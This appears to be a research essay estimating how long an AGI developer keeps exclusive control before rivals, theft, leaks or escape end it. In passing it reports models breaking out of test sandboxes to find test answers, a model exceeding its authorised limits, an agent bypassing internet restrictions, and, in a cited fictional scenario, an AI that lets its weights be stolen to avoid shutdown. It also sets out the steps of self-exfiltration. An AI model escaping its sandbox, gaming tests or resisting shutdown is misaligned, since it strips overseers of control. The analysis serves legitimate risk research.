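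The record so far, though, is modest evidence against a high risk of theft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each had advanced closed models to protect for about 43 months, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. That is 129 company-months without a publicly reported theft of weights. If the true risk had been more than about 2.3% per company per month, the chance of such a record would have been less than 5%. A monthly risk of 2.3% adds up to 17% over eight months.

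This calculation assumes that the public would hear of every theft, which is unlikely. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If we hear of only one theft in three, the same record is compatible with a risk of 7% a month, or 44% over eight months. Past models are also a poor guide to how hard a state would try to get an AGI. Aschenbrenner himself thought in 2024 that stealing GPT-4 wouldn't have done China much good.

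A state might also choose not to use its access. Copying thousands of gigabytes could expose a spy or a hidden program that had taken years to put in place. If Chinese developers could build an equivalent model within about seven months, the state might save its access for something it couldn't get otherwise. This objection is fairly convincing for the models of 2026, which are out of date within months. It's much weaker for an AGI, because a government that thought the next few months would decide the balance of power would have little reason to wait.

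Stronger claims about present theft are hard to believe. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was downloading all American AI research and code every night. Chinese models are seven months behind, so Chinese companies probably don't routinely get American developers' latest work, though a shortage of chips could explain part of the gap. The Chinese government might be stealing the work without sharing it with them. Aschenbrenner also predicted that American developers would leak key breakthroughs to China by the middle of 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether they did, but any leaks haven't been enough for China to catch up.

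The reasons in *AI 2027* should count for more than its date, because Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved to 2029 by September 2025. A later AGI would give developers more time to reach SL4 or SL5, but it would also give spies more time to steal the weights.

A theft during the first eight months therefore seems quite possible, and the 17% to 44% range is probably too low for a state that has made stealing the weights a top priority. Nobody has good enough evidence for a more exact figure.

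### What a thief would gain

China had about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025. To become a second operator, it would need to run the stolen AGI on 174,000 of them, or about 17%. If it used all of them, it could run 57% as many AGIs as OpenAI could at the time. That would be about 2 million AGIs using Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's compute, or about 670 using the highest estimate of the compute each AGI needs.

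China would still be far from having a majority of the world's AI compute. It had just over 5%, a share that has been falling, so it would need nearly ten times as much to reach half. A stolen AGI would presumably help design better chips, but the factories would take years to build. China also couldn't easily rent the difference abroad, because the owners of the chips are mostly American and a large unexplained customer would attract attention.

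Moving an American AGI to China would also take some work, because it would most likely be written for chips from Nvidia, Google or Amazon. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, according to Epoch AI, though Huawei's chips may perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest. Chinese engineers could start on whatever Nvidia chips they had and adapt the software for Huawei's later, perhaps with the AGI's help. This work might add weeks to the time before China became a second operator, but hardly anything to the time before the first outside copy.

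Secrecy would also limit the thief. A state that wanted to hide the theft could give the AGI to its intelligence agencies and a few research groups, but it couldn't let Chinese companies sell the AGI to the public without a believable story about how they had built it. It would also have to take 174,000 H100e from their current users without anyone noticing. A small, secret operation is therefore more likely at first, and the developer might believe for months that it had the only AGI.

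Other thieves would gain less. Aschenbrenner worried about North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups, none of which is likely to have more than a tiny share of the world's AI chips. A criminal group could rent 32 H100s for about $47,000 a month and run a few copies of the AGI for fraud or hacking, or it could sell the weights to someone with more chips. Another large American developer could do the most with the AGI, but it would find it very difficult to hide the theft from its own employees, and it could probably build an equivalent legally within months.

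### Escape

An AGI could also copy itself onto machines its developer doesn't control, the first item on Byrnes's list. It would have to obtain its own weights, find suitable chips, and keep running after its developer and others started looking for it.

Being able to do a professional's work at a computer doesn't imply any of these. Running a model doesn't give it access to its own weights file, so the AGI would face many of the same barriers as a human thief. If it got the weights out, renting the chips legitimately would cost about $47,000 a month, which it could probably earn by doing ordinary work online. Growing into a second operator would be much harder. At $2 an hour each, 174,000 H100s cost about $254 million a month, and few cloud companies would rent out that many without identifying the customer. A public escape would also give governments and cloud companies a strong reason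 to search for the copies.

RepliBench, a set of evaluations AISI published in April 2025, tested present-day models on parts of this problem, namely acquiring resources, copying out weights, setting up a copy on new machines and keeping it running. The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded in more than half of the 20 groups of tasks when given ten attempts, but in only nine groups on the hardest versions. The models could handle simple security but had trouble with identity checks and keeping a copy running reliably. AISI concluded that they didn't pose a credible threat of replicating themselves. In a later report, it put the best models' success rate at about 60% in 2025, up from about 5% in 2023.

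AISI tested the steps separately and in simplified settings, whereas a real escape requires all of them to work against people trying to prevent it. If each of three steps independently succeeded 60% of the time, all three would succeed only 22% of the time. But the models tested are well over a year old, and the systems of 2026 are much better at breaking into computers.

Several incidents this year show how much better AI models have become at breaking into computer systems. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that in July, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was testing the models' ability to attack computers and had switched off some of their usual restrictions. It says they were looking for the answers to the test. CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during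 testing* (2026) describes three cases in which Anthropic's models entered outside organisations' systems, and Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reports a fourth.

By the definitions used here, the models apparently did not escape, although press reports often said they had. An agent sends commands over a network, but the model that chooses the commands runs wherever its weights are loaded. OpenAI said its models gained internet access and entered another company's servers, but it did not mention their weights leaving. The models were therefore almost certainly still running on chips that OpenAI controlled, and OpenAI could stop them by shutting down the test. The same seems to be true of Anthropic's models. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that harmful software written by one of them ran on 15 outside systems, but this was a small program, not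 a copy of the model.

None of these incidents would have ended the exclusive period if the models had been AGIs. Taylor may be right that a barely general AGI would be less likely to escape than a superintelligence, but the incidents weaken his point, because models that fall short of AGI can already find unknown security flaws and use them to leave a test environment. Weights should have better protection than a test environment, and the incidents don't show that the models could have overcome that protection.

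The July incident also roughly indicates how quickly a developer would notice an escape. Hugging Face was attacked from 11 to 13 July and announced the breach on the 16th, but OpenAI did not work out until the 20th that its own models were probably responsible. An AGI that had copied its weights out during such an attack would have had about a week on its new machines before its developer began to look for it.

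## Keeping the model in-house: caution, secrecy and government restriction

Leak, theft and escape would end the exclusive period against the developer's wishes, but the developer can also end it deliberately by letting other companies host its AGI. It might refuse out of caution, or a government might forbid it. Stewart Hunter and Taylor listed five scenarios in which AI stays near human level for years, and Taylor offered them as reasons to expect a long exclusive period. Byrnes checked each scenario against his four ways the period could end.

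### Five scenarios and four endings

The middle columns show whether Byrnes thought a scenario would hold off each ending.

| Scenario | Escape | Leak or theft | Reinvention | Renting more chips | Taylor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau: progress stops near human level | No | No | No | No | Escape becomes less likely |
| Pause: governments halt development | No | No | Probably not | Probably not | Escape becomes less likely, and a pause might freeze rivals just short of AGI |
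| Collapse: chip production stops | No | No | No | No | None |
| Abstention: developers hold back out of caution | With luck | With luck | For a few months | With luck | Mostly agrees, and other developers might become cautious too |
| Windup: new training runs take a long time to prepare | No | No | No | No | Mostly concedes, but thinks it affects how long the first generation of AGI lasts |

Byrnes was asking what would prevent an ending, but a delay would also lengthen the period in which the AGI runs only on its developer's compute. For estimating the length of that period, he dismissed collapse and windup too quickly.

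If chip production stopped, a developer could no longer acquire most of the world's compute by taking most of the new supply. It would have to buy out existing users one by one, which would probably take longer. The nearest rivals would hardly be affected, because they already have enough chips to build and run an equivalent system. Byrnes also pointed out that a war would make governments less cautious about using AGI and more eager to steal it.

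Long preparation times could delay reinvention. If a training run took a year to plan, pay for and carry out, a rival that had not begun when the first AGI appeared would be at least a year behind. But Taylor conceded too much here, because the largest companies now prepare similar runs at about the same time, so most of a rival's preparation would already be done.

Refusing to let other companies host the AGI does more than either to extend the developer's exclusive period, but only until a rival builds its own AGI. Refusal keeps the AGI on its developer's chips for longer without extending the developer's lead. If the nearest rival is five months behind, a developer that lets cloud companies host the AGI at once has no exclusive period by the strictest measure, while one that refuses may have five months.

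A pause could lengthen the lead if it also stopped rivals. If an American pause didn't bind Chinese companies, they would be free to close a gap of about seven months. Taylor hoped that the arrival of AGI might persuade other developers to take the risks seriously, though he thought they might be more likely to see a profitable path and speed up.

### Refusing hosts and refusing customers

A developer can sell access to its AGI while running it only in its own data centres, where customers send their requests. Selling access therefore doesn't end the exclusive period, and a developer gives up much less by refusing outside hosts than by refusing customers.

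The main reason for a developer not to let other companies host its model is that the weights could be stolen. Every company that holds the weights adds staff who could leak them, and an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked its Miqu model. The developer would give up fairly little by refusing, since serving models through partners took only about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, but it would lose some customers who want to buy everything from their usual cloud company.

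A developer might also refuse customers because they could use the AGI to attack computers or design weapons, or because selling it would show rivals that AGI is possible. The developer may also want the AGI's labour for itself. According to Anthropic, its staff used Claude Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data, among other tasks. Serving customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, so a similar developer that stopped selling could give up to 37% more compute to everything else.

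Selling access to the model also lets rivals distil it. *The Zero-Day Monster*, a newsletter article, cites Anthropic as saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fake accounts to obtain 16 million exchanges without permission. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary programmer could easily match.

Charging for access does little to stop a rival from copying the model. Anthropic charges $50 per million tokens for Claude Fable 5. At that price, a rival would pay $200,000 for 4 billion tokens, which may be enough to copy much of a reasoning model's ability. A price high enough to deter a rival with billions of dollars would drive away nearly all other customers.

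A developer can instead try to block the requests. FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, First Public Mythos Model* reports that suspected distillation requests to Fable 5 are redirected to an older model, Opus 4.8. This probably works best against crude attempts, since a rival can make its questions look like ordinary work. Selling only to customers whose identity and purpose the developer has checked protects the model better, but gives up most of the market.

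### What refusal costs

Anthropic's accounts show how long a leading developer could manage without customers. Its revenue and operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 imply operating costs of about $17.5 billion, or $5.8 billion a month, and by thezvi's account it had $131 billion on hand:

$131 billion ÷ $5.8 billion a month ≈ 22 months

If its costs doubled, the developer could last 11 months. Either figure is longer than the two to eight months a rival would probably need to build an equivalent. A developer this rich could therefore keep its AGI entirely to itself until a rival had one, although its shareholders might object and a smaller company could not afford to do the same.

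A developer that kept its AGI in-house could still sell its weaker models. Anthropic did this for most of the second quarter of 2026, when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public, and its revenue grew by about 146% that quarter. Customers who can't buy a company's best model may accept its next best, at least until a competitor offers something better.

The greater cost is the lost revenue from the AGI itself, which depends on how much compute it needs. If an AGI needs as much compute as Carlsmith's figure for the brain, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have run about 3.4 million AGIs. Finding buyers for all of them at $10 an hour would bring in about $25 billion a month, which a developer would find very hard to turn down. With the highest estimate of inference costs, the same chips could run fewer than 1,200 AGIs, each costing about $3,000 an hour. Few customers would want one,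 so a developer would lose little by refusing them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too good at finding security flaws to release publicly, and gave it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but it promised up to $100 million in free use, so it can't have expected to earn much.

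The table counts days from 15 February, because Cloutier and colleagues assume that the model finished training in the middle of that month.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since training |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview | 51 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Pro | 67 |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the programme to about 150 more organisations | 107 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its partners | 114 |
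| 12 June | A US government order leads Anthropic to withdraw both | 117 |
| 1 July | Both return | 136 |

Probably only Anthropic's staff and testers used Mythos Preview in the first seven weeks. After that, the restriction limited who could use the model much more than who could host it. Partners could reach it through Anthropic's own service or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were all building competing models. If those three companies controlled the chips that served it, the first outside copies were running by 7 April.

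Caution was also a reason to share Mythos Preview, because somebody had to repair the flaws it found before attackers had a similar model. It had found thousands, and over 99% of them were still unpatched in April, according to the blog post *Everything an AI Knows about another AI* (2026). Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) considers it sensible to share it first with the largest software companies, because models like Mythos are best at attacking the widely used programs these companies make. But a skilled attacker could also use such a model against medical devices or a regional bank's systems, whose makers were less likely to have early access.

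Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and Anthropic was admitting organisations in more than 15 countries. The developer of a dangerous AGI would face the same pressure to widen access, because each government and software company would have a good argument for being among the defenders.

Anthropic seems to have expected a longer head start than it got. *Everything an AI Knows about another AI* reports that Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar abilities in six to 18 months. That source is a blog, so it is weak evidence, and the announcement that Willison (2026) quotes says only that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, said that other companies were already building such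 systems.

OpenAI took about two weeks to match Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of public test results, finds the two models essentially tied on every cybersecurity test that allows a comparison. On many other good benchmarks, Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend by a month or two on average. OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 running before releasing it, so the lag between the working systems could have been even shorter, depending on when each company finished.

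Open-weight models took longer to catch up. In April, Alex Stamos, a security expert at the firm Corridor, guessed that defenders had about six months before they did, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best models on its cyber index, roughly level with the best models of that spring. Stamos was probably about right, though any measured lag depends on the test.

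If Mythos Preview had been an AGI, and GPT-5.5 its equivalent, a second operator would have appeared no later than 67 days after training ended. That is near the low end of the two-to-eight-month range. Nobody would have needed to steal anything, and stricter secrecy at Anthropic would not have changed the date.

It is less clear why Anthropic ended its own restriction after only 63 days. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company thought in April that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release. By June it had safeguards that block most dangerous requests. GPT-5.5 had also been on sale for almost seven weeks by then, and sceptics cited by Epoch AI pointed out that no cyber catastrophe had followed. Withholding a capability that a competitor already sells does little for safety, so competition may have mattered as much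 as the safeguards.

A shortage of chips may have made it easier for Anthropic to delay the release. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions after two weeks and restore it when the company had enough capacity. If Anthropic had released the model in April, it might have been unable to serve everyone who wanted it.

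### Why an AGI might go differently

Mythos Preview could not do most jobs, and neither can its successors. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects. An AGI should score close to 100%.

The danger of Mythos was also fairly easy to separate from its uses. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, so Anthropic can sell programming help to everyone and keep the cyber abilities for vetted customers. But an AGI might be dangerous mainly because it can do so many kinds of work, including AI research. Its developer could hardly block AI research without also blocking much ordinary programming, so it might decide not to sell access at all.

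However, a developer could earn far more from selling an AGI than from selling Mythos, and governments and rivals would have far more reason to want it. The Mythos case is therefore good evidence of how quickly a close competitor catches up, but poor evidence of how long a developer would hold back a system that could replace most office workers.

### OpenAI's two decisions

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra much more briefly. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated the model critical on its own cyber-risk scale, the first of its models to reach that level. Two days later, on 3 September, it began giving a limited set of organisations access and promised the model to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI also planned to offer Astra through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, so if Astra had been an AGI, copies could have been running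 on those companies' computers within weeks.

OpenAI treated the next version far more strictly. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Vetting customers would not solve this, because the model could misbehave for an honest customer too. A developer whose AGI had this fault would have a strong reason to keep it off all outside machines until the fault was fixed, and nobody can say how long that would take.

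The same fault limits what the developer can do with the model. The Press Trust of India reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that, after another incident that month, OpenAI said it would pause even the use of tools by its most capable models. A developer might be afraid to run its AGI even if it had the only one for half a year.

Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and reports that it beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on every test for which the company gives both scores. Developers choose which scores to publish, but these results fit Byrnes's view that one company's restraint delays reinvention by a few months at most.

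### What a government can stop

The June 2026 order shows how fast a government can cut customers off from a model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived by letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone the same day.

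Amazon had told the government about a way around the safeguards, and the White House was worried about Chinese access, according to RANE (2026). Anthropic replied that the method revealed only minor flaws and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too. It then trained a filter that blocks the method more than 99% of the time, Free Press Journal reports. The government first allowed some American operators of critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

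For an AGI, an order like this would keep it on its developer's own compute for longer and might shorten the developer's lead. A pause lengthens the exclusive period only if it slows the companies behind the leader enough to preserve its lead, and this order restricted Anthropic without slowing its competitors. It also kept Anthropic's foreign researchers from using the best model for nearly three weeks. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the critic Gary Marcus, who thought the order would drive Chinese-born researchers back to China, where they might work for a rival.

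The United States has also had a general rule on weights, though it never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Commerce Department published in January 2025, added the first export control on the weights of advanced closed models. The rule worked as follows:

- A company needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations, whatever the destination, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains.
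- Companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries had an exception, except for exports to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China.
- Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models weaker than the best open ones.
- Whoever stored the most advanced American weights abroad had to meet strict security conditions, according to another law firm, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

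The training run in Stewart Hunter and Taylor's example, at 2e29 operations, is 2,000 times above the threshold. The kind of AGI that Byrnes expects could be far below it. Two weeks on a gaming card at 1e14 operations per second come to

1e14 × 14 × 86,400 ≈ 1.2e20 operations

which is less than a millionth of 2e29 and still some 800,000 times below the threshold. The rule would have missed such an AGI altogether. Even for a large language model, it would have done nothing to stop an American developer from letting an American cloud company host the weights at home. Its use would have been to keep copies out of badly protected foreign data centres.

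In May 2025 the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the administration formally removed most of it, including the control on weights, on 19 November 2026. Developers now face fewer formal restrictions than they would have under the old rule. But the June order came while that rule was unenforced, so a developer with an AGI could not assume that the government would not intervene.

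The November rule controls access to chips instead. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s.

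That is enough for 23 copies of the hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters, so the rule can't prevent a Chinese company from running a stolen AGI on rented foreign chips. But the rule could make becoming a second operator much harder for such a company, because that would take about 230 times the limit. It may also slow Chinese developers' own training runs, because data centres that already serve them above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). Slower training would put Chinese developers further behind, but it would not affect the American rivals that are likely to build an equivalent first.

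A government could go further and move the AGI onto its own secure machines, in the kind of project that Aschenbrenner's security expert thought necessary to make theft unlikely. Under the control test, the government would then have an outside copy, and with enough chips it would be a second operator. If it also took over the company's staff and data centres, it would in effect become the developer, and the exclusive period would continue.

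The government could also require better security and leave the AGI with the company. Current American measures fall short of that. In the accord they signed in September, the leading companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, and they have since said that an independent committee will meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). These commitments concern the models' capabilities and safety, and the accord relies on self-regulation. None would require a company to protect its weights against a foreign intelligence agency.

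The government has also created the Super Intelligence Force, which has told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A separate Justice Department task force is meant to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals (Engadget, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*). Reporting incidents quickly might help the government find a thief or an escaped copy sooner, but it can't bring the weights back.

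European and Chinese rules mostly concern models that a company offers to others. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models on the European market, and Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict or withdraw one. China's interim measures on generative AI (2023) apply only to services offered to the public in China. An American developer that used its AGI only in its own American data centres would largely avoid both sets of rules. A developer that wanted to sell in Europe or China would have to comply first, which makes it slightly more likely to keep the AGI in-house for longer.

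## How the possible endings combine into one duration

The exclusive period stops as soon as any one ending happens, though secrecy, good security and government orders can each hold off some of them. Suppose a developer expects a rival to take six months on average, a thief two years and an escape five years. It should expect an exclusive period of less than six months, because sometimes the thief or the AGI will be quicker than the rival. The expected length still depends mostly on the fastest route.

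### Adding the rates together

The simplest calculation gives each ending a constant rate and treats the endings as independent. All the waits in the table are assumptions. The six-month wait for a rival is within the two to eight months suggested by recent lags. The mean wait of 24 months for a leak or theft implies a 28% chance over eight months, which is within the earlier range of 17% to 44%. Hardly any evidence supports the 60-month wait for an escape.

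| Ending | Assumed mean wait | Rate per month | Chance that it comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival builds an equivalent | 6 months | 1/6 | 74% |
| Leak or theft | 24 months | 1/24 | 19% |
| Escape | 60 months | 1/60 | 7% |

The three rates add up to 0.225 per month, so

mean length = 1 ÷ 0.225 ≈ 4.4 months

median length = 0.693 ÷ 0.225 ≈ 3.1 months

The median is lower because a few long periods pull up the mean. The period has a 20% chance of ending within the first month and a 7% chance of lasting more than a year.

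Preventing every leak and theft would be very hard, and here it would lengthen the mean only from 4.4 months to about 5.5. If the rival took 12 months instead of six, the mean would rise to about 7.1. With no rival and the same risks of leak, theft and escape, it would be about 17 months.

This calculation leaves out renting more chips because that doesn't end the developer's control. It also leaves out hosting by cloud companies because the developer chooses when to allow it.

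### A rival with a schedule

If the rate is constant, a rival that has been trying for a year is no more likely to finish next week than one that started yesterday. This might be a fair description of unknown groups looking for the new low-compute algorithm that Byrnes expects, since one of them could have the right idea on any day. A fixed lag is a better model for a known competitor such as Google or OpenAI, which may have a training run half finished when the first AGI appears.

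Suppose the nearest rival will finish exactly four months after the leader, while the other two endings keep their constant rates, which add up to 0.0583 per month. The chance that a leak, theft or escape comes before the rival finishes is

1 − e^(−0.0583 × 4) ≈ 21%

The mean length is then 0.208 ÷ 0.0583, or about 3.6 months. In the other 79% of cases the period lasts exactly four months.

The mean is lower than in the first model only because this rival is faster. A rival with a constant rate and a mean wait of four months would give a mean duration of 3.2 months, since it would sometimes finish in the first few weeks. Security also matters less against a rival with a schedule, since preventing every leak and theft would lengthen the mean duration only from 3.6 months to 3.9.

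Nobody will know the lag exactly in advance, but this uncertainty has little effect on the results. If every lag between two and eight months is equally likely, the mean duration is 4.3 months and the chance that the weights get out first is 25%. A long lag affects the results much more.

| Rival's lag | Chance that leak, theft or escape comes first | Mean length of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 11% | 1.9 months |
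| 4 months | 21% | 3.6 months |
| 8 months | 37% | 6.4 months |
| 12 months | 50% | 8.6 months |
| 24 months | 75% | 12.9 months |

A developer two years ahead of its rival averages only about 13 months of exclusive use, because somebody will probably take the weights, or the AGI will escape, before the rival finishes its own. Preventing every leak and theft would extend this to nearly 20 months. Security therefore adds a great deal of exclusive time for a developer without close rivals, but very little for one with them.

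### When one ending affects another

These calculations assume that the endings are independent, but a single decision by the developer can affect more than one of them. If it announces an AGI, rivals learn that AGI is possible and spies learn where to find it. Keeping the AGI secret slows several routes at once, because rivals have no proof that it can be built and no outputs to distil, and fewer people know that the weights are worth stealing.

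Developers have kept some systems to themselves for even longer than OpenAI kept GPT-4. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reports that OpenAI finished its speech generator, Voice Engine, in late 2022, more than a year before making it public. Companies that expect the winner of the race to take everything might stop telling competitors anything about their best systems.

To see how a common cause affects the estimate, suppose secrecy makes every wait in the first table 50% longer and an announcement halves it. The mean is then 6.7 months for a secretive developer and 2.2 months for an open one. If both kinds of developer are equally likely, the overall mean is still 4.4 months, but neither kind has a mean close to that. The example probably exaggerates the effect of secrecy, because a rival already training an equivalent system doesn't need to hear about the first one.

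Spies may also learn of an AGI before its developer announces it. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, China has spies inside every leading American AI company. They report what the best unreleased model can do, and the Chinese government orders its hackers to steal it.

The risk of theft also depends on how far behind the thief is. In *AI 2027*, Chinese intelligence agencies step up their plans to steal the leading company's weights because China is falling behind. They believe they could probably succeed only once, since the company would notice and improve its security, so they have to decide whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one. If real agencies think this way, the risk of theft would jump when an AGI appeared.

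A long lag can make a foreign government try harder to steal the weights, which makes very long exclusive periods less likely than the table suggests. With a lag of 12 months and a mean wait of 24 months for a leak or theft, the exclusive period averages 8.6 months. If the government tries twice as hard and halves that wait, the average falls to 7.0 months. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a huge lead is unlikely if nobody can stop well-resourced thieves, because competitors can always catch up by stealing the weights. This applies only to competitors that can also run and improve the stolen model.

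A theft before any AGI exists can also shorten the exclusive period, by speeding up a rival's own work. In *AI 2027*, the leading company's first research model makes the company's progress on algorithms 50% faster, and a rival that stole the model could gain nearly as much. Algorithms account for about half of AI progress in the scenario, and extra compute accounts for the rest. The rival would therefore advance about 25% faster overall and finish six months of work in a little under five.

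Renting more chips to run the AGI also tends to raise the risk of a leak or theft, because the developer will usually have to store the weights at more sites, owned by more companies. OpenAI added Google as a supplier in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026, according to Epoch AI. Suppose half the risk of leak and theft comes from the data centres and the developer triples the number of sites. The mean wait for a leak or theft then falls from 24 months to 12. If a rival is four months behind, the chance that the weights get out first rises from 21% to 33%. A few very large sites would be easier to guard than many small ones, but the developer has to use whichever sites have the chips.

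Escape and theft could be the same event. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, an AI called Agent-4 expects its developer to shut it down. It considers copying itself out but keeps this as a last resort, because it would then have few chips and no allies. Instead, Agent-4, which does much of the company's security work, lets the next Chinese attempt to steal it succeed. The scenario is fiction, but the reasoning is sensible. A developer that relied on its AGI to guard the weights could not treat the two risks as separate.

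Some endings could delay others. A publicly known escape might lead governments to restrict every developer, including rivals weeks from finishing their own AGI. A theft that the developer detects would probably lead to better security, although the thief would already have a copy. The effects that shorten the period seem stronger, mainly because a government that can't build an AGI soon has a strong reason to steal one.

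### The same events, three end points

The calculations so far use the first outside copy as the end point, and any of the three endings produces one. The other two end points require more than a copy of the weights.

| Event | First outside copy | Second operator | Majority of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large rival builds an equivalent | Yes | Yes | Only together with others |
| A state secretly steals the weights | Yes | Only if it uses enough chips | No |
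| Somebody publishes the weights | Yes | If a large organisation adopts the model | Only if the big chip owners do |
| The AGI escapes | Yes | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Cloud companies host the AGI | Yes | If they do so at scale | Helps |
| The developer rents more chips | No | No | Yes, if it gets most of the new supply |

A large American rival would reach the first two end points at about the same time, so when that rival is close behind, the mean wait for a second operator is only slightly longer than for the first outside copy. If one in three leaks or thefts immediately leads to a second operator, and no escape does, the mean time to a second operator with a rival four months behind is 3.9 months, compared with 3.6 months for the first outside copy. With a rival two years behind, the means are about 20 months and 13 months. A developer with a long lead could easily lose a copy to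 an intelligence agency and still be the only one running AGIs at scale for another half a year.

How much a thief could do with a stolen AGI depends on how many chips it has. In *AI 2027*, the thief is China, which has about 12% of the world's AI compute in 2026. That is more than twice the share Epoch AI estimates China had at the end of 2025, so China would probably find it harder to become a second operator now than in the story.

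In the AI Futures Project's scenario, several of the possible endings occur within about two months of Agent-4 first working. The leading company has Agent-4 in September 2027. Chinese hackers secretly take a full copy in early October, and within weeks it is working throughout the leading Chinese company. On 5 November the AI arranges for its weights to appear on public download sites, so any government with enough chips can run it. By then the US government has ordered the original developer to shut down its own copies. Most of the world's chips are still doing something else at that point.

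A majority is a different kind of end point because several routes can each contribute part of the compute, whereas the other end points are reached as soon as any one route succeeds. Suppose five developers each control 12% of the world's AI compute, and one reaches AGI first, with the others following three, five, eight and 14 months later. A second operator appears at three months, but at eight months the four developers with AGIs still control only 48% of the world's compute. They would probably not have to wait another six months for the fifth, since renting just over 2% more would give them a majority.

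The five largest American developers had about 38% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks the chips that cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models might account for up to another 5%. If the five developers' combined compute grew a third faster than the world's total, as Epoch AI's example assumes for the top two, their share would pass half in about 11 months. Nobody outside Google and Meta knows whether their laboratories' compute is growing that fast. But if AGI arrives in 2027 or later, the leading developers may already control most of the world's AI compute. How soon AGI ran on a majority of it would then depend mainly on how soon the third, fourth and fifth developers caught up.

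They would also have to use nearly all their chips to run AGIs, including those they now use for research. AGIs that did the research would count towards the majority, but the training runs they started would not. If AGIs were as expensive to run as the highest estimate implies, it might be years before they used half the world's compute.

Rental alone would probably take one to two years under the more plausible assumptions about new supply. With several rivals, a majority is possible within a year. A secret theft would hardly bring the date forward.

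"A few months" and "years" can therefore both be right about the same AGI. A few months is a good estimate for the first outside copy or a second operator when a close rival exists. A majority could easily take a year or two, or longer if AGIs are expensive. Byrnes meant his figure for a majority, but it fits a second operator better. It would be closer for a majority if his algorithm, which is cheap to run, spread to millions of home computers. Taylor's "substantial" period is most defensible for a majority.

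### Published estimates

Most published figures measure how far ahead a company or country would be, and few concern where copies of its AGI would run.

| Source | Estimate | What would end the lead or period |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | A few months | AGIs run on most of the world's compute |
| Taylor | "Substantial", with no figure | Not stated |
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | Years, if American developers protect their secrets | China builds an equivalent |
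| *AI 2027* | 3 to 9 months | Another company matches the leader |
| *AI 2027* | About 6 months | China's best company matches the leader |
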